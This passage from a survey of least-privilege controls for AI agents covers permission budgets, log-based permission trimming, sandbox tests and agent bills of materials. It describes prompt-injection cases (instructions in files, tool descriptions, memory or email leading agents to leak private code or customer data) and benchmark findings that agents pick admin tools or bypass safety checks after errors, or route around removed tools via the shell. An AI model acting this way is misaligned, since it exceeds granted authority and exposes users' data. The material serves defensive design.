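- *h* is 1 for a first request and rises with repetition. In the example, each earlier request adds 0.25, and that addition halves every 30 minutes.
- *s* is 1 / (1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. It is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

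Suppose a developer asks the coding assistant to fix a failing build in a public repository. At rest the assistant may read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so *s* is 1.5. It borrows permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository is an outward channel, so the session now has two of the three properties and *s* rises to 3. The earlier request adds 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 0.22, to *h*. The new total is 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.

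The system accepts the request if the budget could sustain this rate for ten minutes. That would take 140 units, and the budget holds up to 600, so the assistant gets its permission. It finishes six minutes later and gives both permissions back, having used about 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. An agent that tries to save its budget therefore has a reason to read before it requests permission to write.

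Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack in which an injected instruction tells the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant gains access to eight private repositories before its budget prevents it from opening a ninth. It cannot publish what it has read, because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget limits how much private code the assistant can read, but only the ban on that combination stops the leak. Any action that would do irreversible harm within seconds should therefore be banned outright or require separate approval for each use.

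The scheme has not been tested. Its inventors chose the numbers for illustration and generated the example with a short simulation. Its guarantees hold only if the agent has no way to act without going through the component that issues permissions, so an access token left in a settings file would defeat them. Someone must also correctly label which tools bring in untrusted text, expose sensitive data or reach outside systems. It is uncertain how much agents would respond to the prices, although *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that labels on tools made most models slower to pick a needlessly powerful one. The enforced limits hold even if the model ignores every price.

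### When nobody can list the needs in advance

The main objection to all these schemes is that nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose agent will need. In the to-do list example, the user's request gave no hint that the agent would need Slack. Rules fixed in advance can be both too loose and too strict. When Joos and Pradel tested the hand-written rules of an earlier system, AgentSpec, against their malicious tool, the rules allowed the deletion but blocked seven harmless calls, some of them edits to source files. An operator who faces constant refusals can widen the limits or let the agent ask a person whenever it reaches one.

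Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. The more recent *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how people make such decisions, using interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a follow-up survey of 115. Respondents were more comfortable with bounded, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. But they judged agents mostly by what they could see, such as outputs and changed files, and were less sure what else the agents did. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. The study relies on self-reported habits, and some interviewees came from the researchers' professional network, so actual behaviour may be less careful.

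An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, is more troubling for advance limits. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Users' own policies blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automatic review by a model. Most of the actions that went too far had a person's explicit approval. Limits written by users may be worse than the decisions they replace.

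Users who tire of prompts may also grant more access than they intend. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and, tired of being asked, selects "Always Allow". The permission covers the search tool, not the folder, so the agent can later search the whole home directory without another prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated the general problem in their principle of *psychological acceptability*, which requires a protection mechanism to be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

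### Coarse limits and fewer questions

Advocates of advance limits can reply that an operator can set a useful limit without predicting every call. An operator who knows only which of the coding assistant's 50 repositories a task concerns can remove 98% of the combinations of tool and repository while leaving every tool available in that repository. The operator may also find it easier to list what the agent must never do than everything it will need. For example, a ban on publishing after reading private data is short and covers tasks nobody has anticipated.

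The agent can then ask for permission less often, and the questions can be more precise. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. Li and colleagues' ConLeash system lets the user choose how broad a permission to grant. If the agent asks to search for prices, the user can allow it to search only the current file or everything in the sales folder. ConLeash turns the answer into a rule. If the user allows the whole folder, ConLeash permits later searches there and asks again if the agent goes beyond it. Users can also set bans that no later approval can override, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to outsiders.

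On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 13 real MCP servers, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that crossed a boundary. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 crossings (95.5%). In a user study, 16 people chose a lasting but limited permission 3.5 times as often as they chose an unlimited one under ordinary prompts, but the sample is too small to show that users would stay careful for months. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and ConLeash lets users make approvals permanent. A tired user could still widen the limits, though by one folder at a time instead of a whole disk.

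Parkinson and colleagues propose combining related permission requests into one. In their attack example, the owner receives a single request covering 22 private repositories while the agent is supposed to be summarising public issues. The system that issues permissions supplies the explanation, because an injected instruction may control what the agent says. Such a request would look suspicious even to a hurried owner, but nobody has yet tested whether owners would refuse it.

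These replies do not fully answer the objection for an agent meant to handle any task. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how risk is handled in agent products, found that developers often had to restrict the qualities that made the system an agent, including its autonomy and tool use. The six agencies accept such restrictions when they advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks.

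### What narrow limits cost

Some designs cause far more failed tasks than others. In Joos and Pradel's tests, agents completed 72.9% of their tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. A rival defence stopped about as many attacks, but its agent completed almost no tasks, about 72 percentage points fewer than with AgentBouncer. Judging a defence therefore requires the rate of completed tasks as well as the rate of successful attacks. All these tasks came from a benchmark of software repairs, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that handle mail or purchases.

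Delay depends mostly on who or what makes the decision. ConLeash compares each call with its stored rules in about 8 milliseconds. AgentBouncer, which sometimes consults a language model, adds 47 seconds and about a third of a US cent to each task. The closest existing defence of the same type adds about three and a half minutes, 4.5 times as long. A person can take far longer. In the example of elastic least privilege, a request to the owner expires after 30 minutes, and the agent may be unable to continue until then. An attacker who made the agent use up its budget could therefore block legitimate work without stealing anything.

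Operators also have to write and maintain the limits. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that policy-based controls require comprehensive rules, and that an error in those rules can create a vulnerability or break something that worked. Even a sound ban will sometimes stop legitimate work. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that has read untrusted text cannot move private code into a public repository unless its owner approves an exception, even if the owner wants the code moved.

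For an agent that does one job repeatedly, these drawbacks are modest, because someone can write the rules once and rarely has to change them. For a general assistant, the operator must either accept coarse limits and some interruptions or learn more accurately what the agent needs, for example from logs of the permissions it has used.

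## The case for cutting permissions to observed use, and whether use shows need

An operator can let an agent work for a few weeks, check its access logs to see which permissions it used, and remove the rest. Nobody has to predict the agent's needs, and the method works for agents already in production with more access than anyone intended. The reduction can be large, since cloud accounts in Microsoft's 2023 report used about 1% of their permissions. If the coding assistant with access to 50 repositories uses eight tools in five of them over a month, it uses at most 40 of its roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The operator could remove the other 98% without affecting anything the assistant did that month.

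Mistakenly removing a permission is also easier to notice than mistakenly keeping one. If the assistant later needs a permission that the operator removed, the call fails and someone can restore the permission. A surplus permission causes no error, so it can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. In AWS's guidance for agents, the first of the eight steps in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* is to generate policies from usage data.

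### From access logs to a narrower policy

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. The operator turns on logging for the systems the agent can reach. Each event should contain the agent's identity, the operation and the resource.
2. The operator groups the events of all running copies of the same agent.
3. A program subtracts the permissions in those events from the permissions the agent holds. The remainder is unused.
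4. The program drafts a policy that allows only what the agent used, and a person reviews it.
5. The new policy runs in report-only mode, which logs every call it would have refused but lets the call through.
6. If the refusals in that log all seem right, the operator enforces the policy, and repeats the exercise at intervals. AWS suggests every quarter.

*How to Identify and Reduce Excessive Permissions in AI Workloads* (Ben Naim, 2026) illustrates the result with an agent that is allowed to perform every action on one storage bucket, a container for files in Amazon's cloud. In 14 days of logs, the agent only reads files and lists the bucket's contents. Its new role allows only those two actions, and only in the folder the agent reads from. An attacker who hijacked the agent afterwards could still copy the files in that folder but no longer delete or overwrite them.

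In the second step, Ben Naim adds up the events for the whole deployment because agents often run as short-lived copies, called pods, on Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. A pod may last only hours, so a separate record for each one would keep restarting and never be complete.

Grouping too broadly causes the opposite problem. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a knowledge assistant and an IT support agent that both use a tool that reads files. The assistant needs office documents, and the support agent needs system configuration files. A policy drawn from their combined logs would let each agent read both kinds of file. Many agents share a service account, which makes their logs hard to separate.

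AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer automates the middle of the procedure. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads CloudTrail, the log of activity in an AWS account, and drafts a policy from what a user or role did in a chosen period. An administrator then fills in the specific resources, adds or removes permissions and attaches the policy. AWS's instructions don't include a report-only trial between review and attachment, so an operator who wants one has to arrange it separately.

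The tool cannot identify individual actions in what AWS calls data events, which include reading a stored file, so it could not have produced the policy in Ben Naim's example. For some services, it shows only that the agent used the service, and the administrator must choose the actions by hand, with some guesswork. The draft also omits the permission to pass a role to another AWS service, because CloudTrail does not track it. The tool reviews refused actions as well as successful ones, so an attack that failed during the observation period could add a new permission to the draft, which would stay there unless the administrator noticed it.

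### How long to watch an agent

An agent may need a permission so rarely that it does not use it during the observation period. If each run needs an operation with probability *p*, independently of the other runs, the chance that *n* runs never need it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an operation needed in one run out of 200, *p* is 0.005. After 300 runs, the chance that it has not appeared is

0.995^300 ≈ 0.22

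So an operator who cuts permissions at that point has a 22% chance of removing this one, even though the agent needs it. It takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the operation at least once. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for 95% is three divided by *p*.

An agent with 20 runs a day reaches 300 in about two weeks and 600 in a month. An agent that runs once a day would need about 20 months to reach 600, but Access Analyzer accepts at most 90 days of logs. In 90 runs, the chance of missing the operation is 64%. A busy account may get less than 90 days, because AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists limits of 25 GB of data and 100,000 log files per analysis.

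Observation is more likely to miss a needed operation if the agent has several rare needs. If each of ten operations is needed independently in one run out of 200, the chance of missing any given one after 300 runs is about 22%, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.22)^10, or about 92%. It takes about 1,050 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

Scheduled work breaks the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose a finance agent posts certain corrections only on the last day of each quarter. A two-week window picked at random includes that day about 15% of the time. Any other two-week window misses it, however many times the agent runs. Even the 90-day maximum can be too short, because the 90 days from 1 October to 29 December contain no quarter-end.

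AWS nevertheless recommends choosing the shortest period possible, because the analysis finishes sooner. The tutorial in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* uses the last seven days, which is reasonable for a demonstration but would be a poor choice for an agent with monthly duties.

Report-only mode reduces the problem because it extends the observation period without breaking anything. If the agent's work stays the same, 300 runs of logging followed by 300 in report-only mode reveal as much as 600 runs of logging. For scheduled tasks, the operator can ask the agent's owner for a calendar and keep the permissions those tasks need. This again requires predicting what the agent will need, but only for a short list of tasks.

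The cuts will still remove some needed permissions, and the way people respond to the resulting errors can undo the cuts. AWS warns against widening an agent's access after each error without checking whether the request was legitimate, since nobody revokes these grants later. It recommends a permission boundary, which limits the agent's access even if someone changes the agent's own policy. Staff can then quickly restore a missing permission within the boundary without accidentally giving the agent access to the whole account.

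### Learning more than a list of permissions

Logs can also support finer rules than a list of operations. In AgentGuardian, a system by Abaev and colleagues, users first give the agent valid requests during a staging phase. The software groups similar inputs into patterns, such as any email address within the organisation. It also graphs the order in which the agent used its tools, drawing an arrow from one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first at least once. In production, a call that fits no pattern or follows no arrow triggers an alert or ends the run. An agent could then be allowed to export data to a file and to send email, but not to do one straight after the other.

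Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, because the software would learn an attack as legitimate behaviour. As a safeguard, the operator can exclude inputs that occur fewer than a minimum number of times. This would drop a single injected instruction, but also the quarter-end corrections, since frequency alone doesn't show whether a rare event is necessary or a mistake. The alternative they offer is manual review, which depends on a reviewer who knows the agent's work.

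A policy for the whole agent also has to cover all its tasks at once. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes a system that learns a separate set of tools for each of six types of task. A small neural network receives the task type and a trust level, then chooses which of 17 tools to show the agent. Its training reward combines a bonus of 1 if the agent completes the task, a penalty with a weight of 0.3 for unnecessary tools, and a penalty with a weight of 5 for calls that a safety filter blocks. These weights favour completing the task over shortening the list of tools, and avoiding blocked calls over both. Whatever the network chooses, fixed rules require a trust level of at least 4 out of 5 for running shell commands and hide the tools for starting further agents.

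### Three kinds of excess

Ben Naim argues that subtracting used from granted permissions finds only one of three kinds of excess. He is a vice-president at ARMO, which sells software for monitoring cloud workloads, and his scheme presents ARMO's product as the way to detect one of the other two. The distinction is still useful, because each kind calls for a different remedy:

- **Unused excess** is a permission that the agent holds but has not exercised. The remedy is a narrower role, as in the storage example.
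- **Unjustified use** means that the agent exercised a permission although its legitimate work did not call for it. Ben Naim would leave the permission in place, restrict which tool calls the agent may make and filter the text that reaches the model.
- **Inherited overreach** is authority that comes from a role above the agent's own account. The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and a narrow role of its own.

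He gives an example of the inherited kind in which a developer gives an agent a broader role while looking for a fault, intends to withdraw it later, and a month on still hasn't. An administrator who edits only the policy on the agent's own account doesn't remove the extra authority, because it comes from the role. Cutting permissions therefore has to start from the agent's effective authority, which means tracing every role that contributes to it.

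His example of unjustified use is an analytics agent that has run scheduled reports on a data warehouse for four months. Its role lets it read every dataset in the project, including a table of customers' personal data that it has never opened. One night it retrieves a document containing an instruction to include customer identifiers in the quarterly summary. The agent follows the instruction and exports 50,000 rows from the warehouse. The next morning the permissions report shows no problem, because the agent has used its role and the tool counts a used permission as justified.

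Ben Naim concludes that narrowing the agent's role is the wrong remedy, since the agent needs the same role for its ordinary reports. But the agent needed to read only one dataset, and the role covered all of them. For four months it had access to the customer table and did not use it. Comparing use with permissions for each dataset at any time before the attack would have exposed this excess access, and a role limited to the one dataset would have blocked the query. The example shows that counting whole roles as used or unused can hide excess permissions, and it supports cutting to observed use if the logs are detailed enough.

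It also shows how quickly the method can go wrong. If the operator first generates a policy the day after the attack, the log will contain a successful read of the customer table, and the new policy will allow it. If the ordinary reports had needed the same table, narrowing the role would not have helped, and the operator would have had to judge whether that night's query was part of the agent's work.

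According to Ben Naim, this judgement requires three linked records: the access event, the tool call that caused it and the text in the model's context before the call. Permission-analysis tools usually record only the access event. ARMO's software links all three and gives each action a deviation score. Operators who treat a permission with unjustified use like any other excess permission tend to remove it, break the agent and then restore everything. In ARMO's experience, some security teams go through this cycle two or three times. Ben Naim would deal with unused permissions first, because they are numerous and easy to remove, then inherited ones, and unjustified use last.

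### When agents choose stronger tools than they need

Unjustified use can also arise without an attacker. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark they built, and six often picked a more powerful tool than they needed. Each of the benchmark's 544 scenarios offers three weaker and three stronger simulated tools, any of which can complete the task. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager in company records. A weaker tool makes the change through the ordinary personnel system, with its checks and audit log, while a stronger one skips the checks by writing directly to the employee database.

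The comparison is fair only if the weaker tools are sufficient. Yang and colleagues therefore used two language models to check whether each tool was sufficient, and kept only the tools that passed both checks. Human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. During a test, the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool while a weaker one remains untried.

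Rates among the 11 models ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 more after trying two. Most models were especially prone to use administrator access or bypass a safety check, and less prone to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

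Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. A model that refuses harmful requests can still use a master credential to correct a staff record. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both became much safer on a test of such requests, but on ToolPrivBench one improved only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other worsened from 50.4% to 60.7%.

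These choices distort a policy generated from logs. If the agent changes the manager through the database, the log records use of the database permission but not the personnel system permission, so the new policy would keep the more dangerous permission and remove the safer one. Yang and colleagues' results show that regular use is poor evidence of need when an agent has several ways to do the same thing. However, they used simulated tools and chose tasks for which a weaker tool was enough, so their rates do not measure how often agents make such choices in production.

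Cutting permissions could make the problem worse. When an operator removes a permission that the agent needs, the agent's next call fails, and failures pushed the models in the benchmark towards stronger tools. Those failures were temporary faults, and an agent may react differently to a plain refusal. But if it turns to a stronger tool that the new policy still allows, the next round of logs will record that tool as one the agent uses.

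### Privilege labels and training

If agents chose weaker tools to begin with, their logs would be a better guide to their needs. One easy way to encourage this is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. In four of them, the model received no extra information, an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, a label on each tool, or both the instruction and the labels. Each label gave a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In the fifth condition, the labels gave each tool's typical response time instead, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. In the main tests, each weaker tool failed on the first call and worked on the second.

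Parkinson and colleagues also counted whether the agent used a stronger tool at any point, even after trying all the weaker ones. The benchmark's own measure omits this, and the results for three of the eight models show why it matters.

| Model | Information given | Stronger tool while a weaker one was untried | Stronger tool at any point | Completed with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
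| Qwen3.5-397B | None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| | Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| | Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| | Labels | 5.5% | 76.5% | 14.2% |
| | Labels and instruction | 1.7% | 57.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| | Labels | 2.4% | 9.7% | 52.4% |
| | Labels and instruction | 0.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |

Privilege labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. In a scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one weaker tool and switched to a stronger one after an error. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction to retry before escalating, it called the first tool again, which worked. The response-time labels did not reduce early use of stronger tools in any model, so the effect of the privilege labels came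 from their content.

For an operator who works from logs, the column for use at any point matters most, because a single use keeps a permission in the generated policy. GPT-5.2 with labels and the instruction used a stronger tool in only 2.4% of scenarios, but over 100 such tasks the chance of at least one use is about 91% (1 − 0.976^100). A minimum-frequency rule would filter out these lapses but also remove permissions that the agent needs only rarely.

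The benchmark exaggerates this risk if real tools fail less often. When every tool worked the first time, two smaller Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues did not repeat that test on the larger models. Their labels also separated weak from strong tools perfectly, which real labels may not do. An agent that avoids stronger tools can also fail to finish the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but with no extra information it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, mostly because it tried each weaker tool once and then reported the failure.

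Developers can also train the model to prefer weaker tools. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of good choices and then rewarded them for completing tasks with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands in a sandbox. They score every action from 0 to 1 on each of six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes. For each kind, the excess in a run is

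excess = max(highest score in the run − score the task requires, 0)

Suppose an agent's task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix. The task requires no changes to data, so any edit counts as excess, even a correct one. The training reward rises when the agent completes the task and falls as the excess increases.

On 500 new tasks, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. On ToolPrivBench, however, the trained model did no better than the original under the standard prompt (45.0% against 45.2%). After Tu and Tu trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's scenarios, the rate fell to 38.0%, or 26.7% with an instruction to use least privilege. The training seems to transfer poorly to unfamiliar kinds of tasks, at least in a model of this size. The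 method also requires someone to decide how much authority each training task needs, which is the judgement that cutting to observed use was supposed to avoid.

### Removing one permission at a time

An experiment can test need more directly by taking a permission away and checking whether the agent can still do the job. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, apply this idea to instruction files in code repositories. Coding agents read these files to learn a project's conventions, and an attacker can hide requests in them. In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The test has five steps:

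1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions.
3. The software restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and runs the task again. The instruction to upload stays in the file, so only the agent's access changes.
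4. The same tests check the finished code from both runs.
5. If both versions pass, and no remaining permission gives the same access, Aletheia marks the missing permission as unnecessary for the task.

The software repeats steps 3 to 5 for each permission, starting from the full set each time. A file that requests *n* permissions therefore takes *n* + 1 runs, or four in this example.

Shi, Chen and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all the malicious files and three of the harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. These figures come from one model and one task, renaming the function. The test was fairly easy because an instruction to upload files has so little to do with renaming a function. Files whose requests are partly useful would be harder to judge.

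A passed sandbox test is stronger evidence about whether a task needs a permission than a log, which records only what the agent did when the permission was available. If the sandbox blocked the access and the tests cover everything that matters, the agent has completed the task without the permission, so the task does not require it. This holds whether or not the agent tried to use the permission.

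A failed test proves much less, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of its eight turns, and might have failed even with the permission. The operator would have to run the test several times with and without the permission and compare the success rates.

An agent that is refused a permission may look for another way to do its task, and tests that examine only the finished code cannot show which way it used. If an operator removes the coding assistant's tool for reading issues, the assistant might fetch issues with a shell command instead. The test would still pass and the narrow tool would seem unnecessary, although the assistant managed without it only because it had a much broader permission.

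Tools that can each be removed alone also can't necessarily all be removed together. Shi, Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two editing tools that can each do the job. The agent succeeds if either one is removed, but fails if both are. In a ToolPrivBench scenario, removing one tool at a time would make all six look unnecessary. An operator could instead start with the most powerful tool and leave each one out if the task still succeeds. The three stronger tools would go first, then two of the weaker ones, and the last would stay because the task fails without it. Aletheia does not do this because it is meant to find suspicious requests, not the smallest workable set of tools.

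Each result applies only to the task tested. The agent may need the same permission for another task, which is why Shi, Chen and colleagues treat a flag as grounds for suspicion rather than proof of malice. To test a production agent, the operator would need a set of representative tasks, each with a way to check the outcome and a sandbox where mistakes do no harm. Testing the coding assistant's 40 tools on 20 tasks would take 820 runs. With such a set, though, the operator of the finance agent can test the quarter-end corrections in January, whereas a log would not show which permissions they use until the end of March.

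## The case for tracking every component an agent depends on

A sandbox test, a list of approved permissions and a month of traces all describe an agent as it was when someone examined it. Suppose the operator of the coding assistant tests all 40 tools and removes the unnecessary ones. A week later, the company that hosts the tool server releases an update that lets one of the remaining tools do more. The assistant's listed permissions have not changed, but nobody has tested the system that is now running. Advocates of component tracking therefore argue that an inventory should come first, because people judge permissions and behaviour for a particular system, and an unrecorded change turns it into a different one.

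An inventory also speeds up the response when researchers report malicious code in a package. A company with 100 agents can look up which of them use the package. Without a list, staff have to search each agent's files, and they may overlook a package that another package installed. After an incident, a dated list narrows the search for causes. If an agent began to act strangely on Tuesday and the only recent change was to its model, on Monday, the model is the first thing to check.

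### Parts that change without a release

Most of an ordinary program's dependencies are code that its owner adds when building a new release. An agent also depends on text and on services that other people run, so its behaviour can change even if its owner changes nothing.

| Dependency | Who can change it | How the change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Its maintainers, or someone who takes over their account | The next installation picks up a newer version |
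| Hosted model | The provider | A different version answers to the same name |
| Local model | Anyone who can write to the model file or its settings | The harness loads the new file at the next start |
| MCP server | Whoever publishes or hosts it | At once if hosted, or at the next start if the launch command fetches the newest version |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the server | The harness reads it when it next asks for the list of tools |
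| Skill | Its author, or anyone who can edit a shared folder | The agent loads the new text in its next run |
| Prompt | The harness's developer, or a team that edits a shared template | The harness sends the new text to the model |
| Memory | The agent itself, and through it anyone whose text it reads | The agent saves something and reads it back later |
| Another agent | That agent's owner | Any of the changes above alters its answers |

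The hosted model is the hardest of these components to track. An example program in *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets the model for both its agents to "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI has pointed at more than one dated version over time. Such a switch would not change the program's code or an inventory that recorded only the name. A change under the same name can be large. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it had made the model too flattering.

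Tool descriptions matter because the model treats them as guidance. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) describes servers whose tool descriptions contain policy, such as an instruction to always send results to a certain place. Anyone who can edit that instruction can redirect the agent without changing any code. In the paper's tests on simulated email, document and cryptocurrency workflows, attacks through tool descriptions or argument schemas succeeded in 22.6% of runs.

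A skill can alter permissions as well as instructions. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, give the example of a skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that helps save changes to a project. Its header lists three Git commands that the agent may run without asking. This permission lasts only for the turn in which someone invokes the skill, though the skill's instructions can stay in the model's context for longer. If the skill's author adds a fourth command to the list, the agent may run that without asking too, even though no program has changed. Xia and colleagues also count instruction files such as AGENTS.md as skills, although the harness loads them in every run and users may not think of them as components.

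An agent's memory can change during an ordinary task, with no installation or login to mark the date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a hostile document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search. The agent saves part of it to long-term memory, and the text influences an unrelated session weeks later.

### From software lists to agent lists

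The bill of materials comes from manufacturing. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) dates its formal adoption for software to 2018, when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration defined it. A software bill of materials lists each component with its version, origin and dependencies. Tools build the list from package manager records, source code, or traces left in a compiled program. Staff can compare the list with CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and follow the dependencies to find every system that contains an affected component.

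Two formats dominate. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, and OWASP maintains CycloneDX. In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for an imaginary package looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "http-client",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }]
}
```

The last line holds a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If someone changes even one character of the file, the hash almost certainly changes too, so an operator can detect an altered package that still carries the old version number.

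*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPDX 3.0 can now describe AI models and datasets, and that a CycloneDX extension records training parameters and data sources. These additions mostly concern how a model was made, so an operator learns little from them about what an agent can do with it. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) notes that a dependency list may show that an agent uses a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

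Agent BOMs add content hashes for prompts and tool descriptions, each component's declared capabilities, and links from an agent to its tools and from each tool to the resources it reaches. Hao and Tan's version also records which arguments could do harm, such as a recipient's address, and whether the server checks them. It labels each tool as a source of protected data, a "sink" that can send or change something, or both. Their program uses only these fields to look for four kinds of design flaw. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.727 out of a possible 1. The number of findings fell from 27 to 16 after Hao and Tan hardened the servers.

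A tool's declared capabilities may not cover everything it can do. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, notes that MCP servers publish the inputs of their tools but not the access they need. A server that offers file search may also run shell commands. Limiting one tool can also leave another route open. When Xia and colleagues applied their design to two existing agent systems, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, their checks found a shell route that the rules for file tools did not cover.

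Operators also need a way to make an accurate list without weeks of typing. Pepe and colleagues' generator copies settings and metrics directly from development records and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. It produced 124 fields across eight projects. The team rated 59% of them free of errors and another 32% good with minor omissions. The copied fields were consistently right. The language model sometimes invented details, and it struggled to describe the documented model's limitations because the project files often did not mention them. Versions and hashes should therefore come from machine records, and a person should check anything a language model has written.

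### One added operation

Consider an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies, which staff check and send. It reaches the mailbox through a tool server that another company publishes. The server moves from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0, and the operator compares the two bills of materials:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Server version | 1.4.2 | 1.5.0 |
| Content hash | 7c1e... | b09a... |
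| Operations | search, read, create draft | search, read, create draft, **send** |
| Effect outside the company | None | Delivers email |
| Permitted recipients | Not applicable | Any address |
| Human approval | Not required | Not required |
| Scope of the token | Drafts and sending | Drafts and sending |
| Linked agents | Support assistant | Support assistant |

A software BOM would contain only the first two rows, which change with every release. The other rows show why this release matters. The token always allowed sending, because the mail provider in this example uses one scope for both drafting and sending. The assistant's granted permissions have not changed, but its effective authority has grown because the server now offers a new operation. The old approval setting made sense when a member of staff sent every message. With the new operation, instructions in a hostile email could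 lead the assistant to forward other customers' messages to a stranger.

The operator can stay on version 1.4.2, hide the new operation, or require approval before each message. Dutta and Moharir's software automatically suggests measures like these. For an agent that can communicate with outsiders, it suggests requiring approval before sending and using a list of permitted domains.

Dutta and Moharir wrote such BOMs for 13 open-source agents and then altered them in 33 places, for instance by adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. Because they made each change in the BOM itself, this shows that a program can compare two structured files, but not that a BOM would record a change to the agent. If the server gains an operation and nobody updates the BOM, the program will find no difference.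 An operator can narrow this gap by generating the tool entries from the list that the server sends to the harness at each start.

They also scored their format against earlier ones on 16 capabilities that a BOM might record. Theirs covered the equivalent of 14, while formats for software, AI and machine learning covered between one and two. They chose the 16 themselves, and most concern an agent's authority, so the comparison mainly confirms that the older formats had a different purpose.

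### Which agent can reach which tool

A complete list of agents, tools and models can still leave out how they work together. In the example program by Wang and colleagues, a research agent that can search the web but has no email tool can hand work to a second agent, which has an email tool but cannot search. The list alone would not show that text from a web page could end up shaping an email.

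AgentFlow finds such paths by static analysis, which means that it examines the program's code without running it. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for the commands with which developers create agents, register tools and hand over work. It recognises 143 of these across five popular programming frameworks.
2. It traces each name back to its definition. When the second agent's tool list contains `send_email`, AgentFlow finds the line that defines this as a remote tool with mandatory approval.
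3. It builds a graph with links for what belongs to an agent, what an agent can start, and where information can flow.

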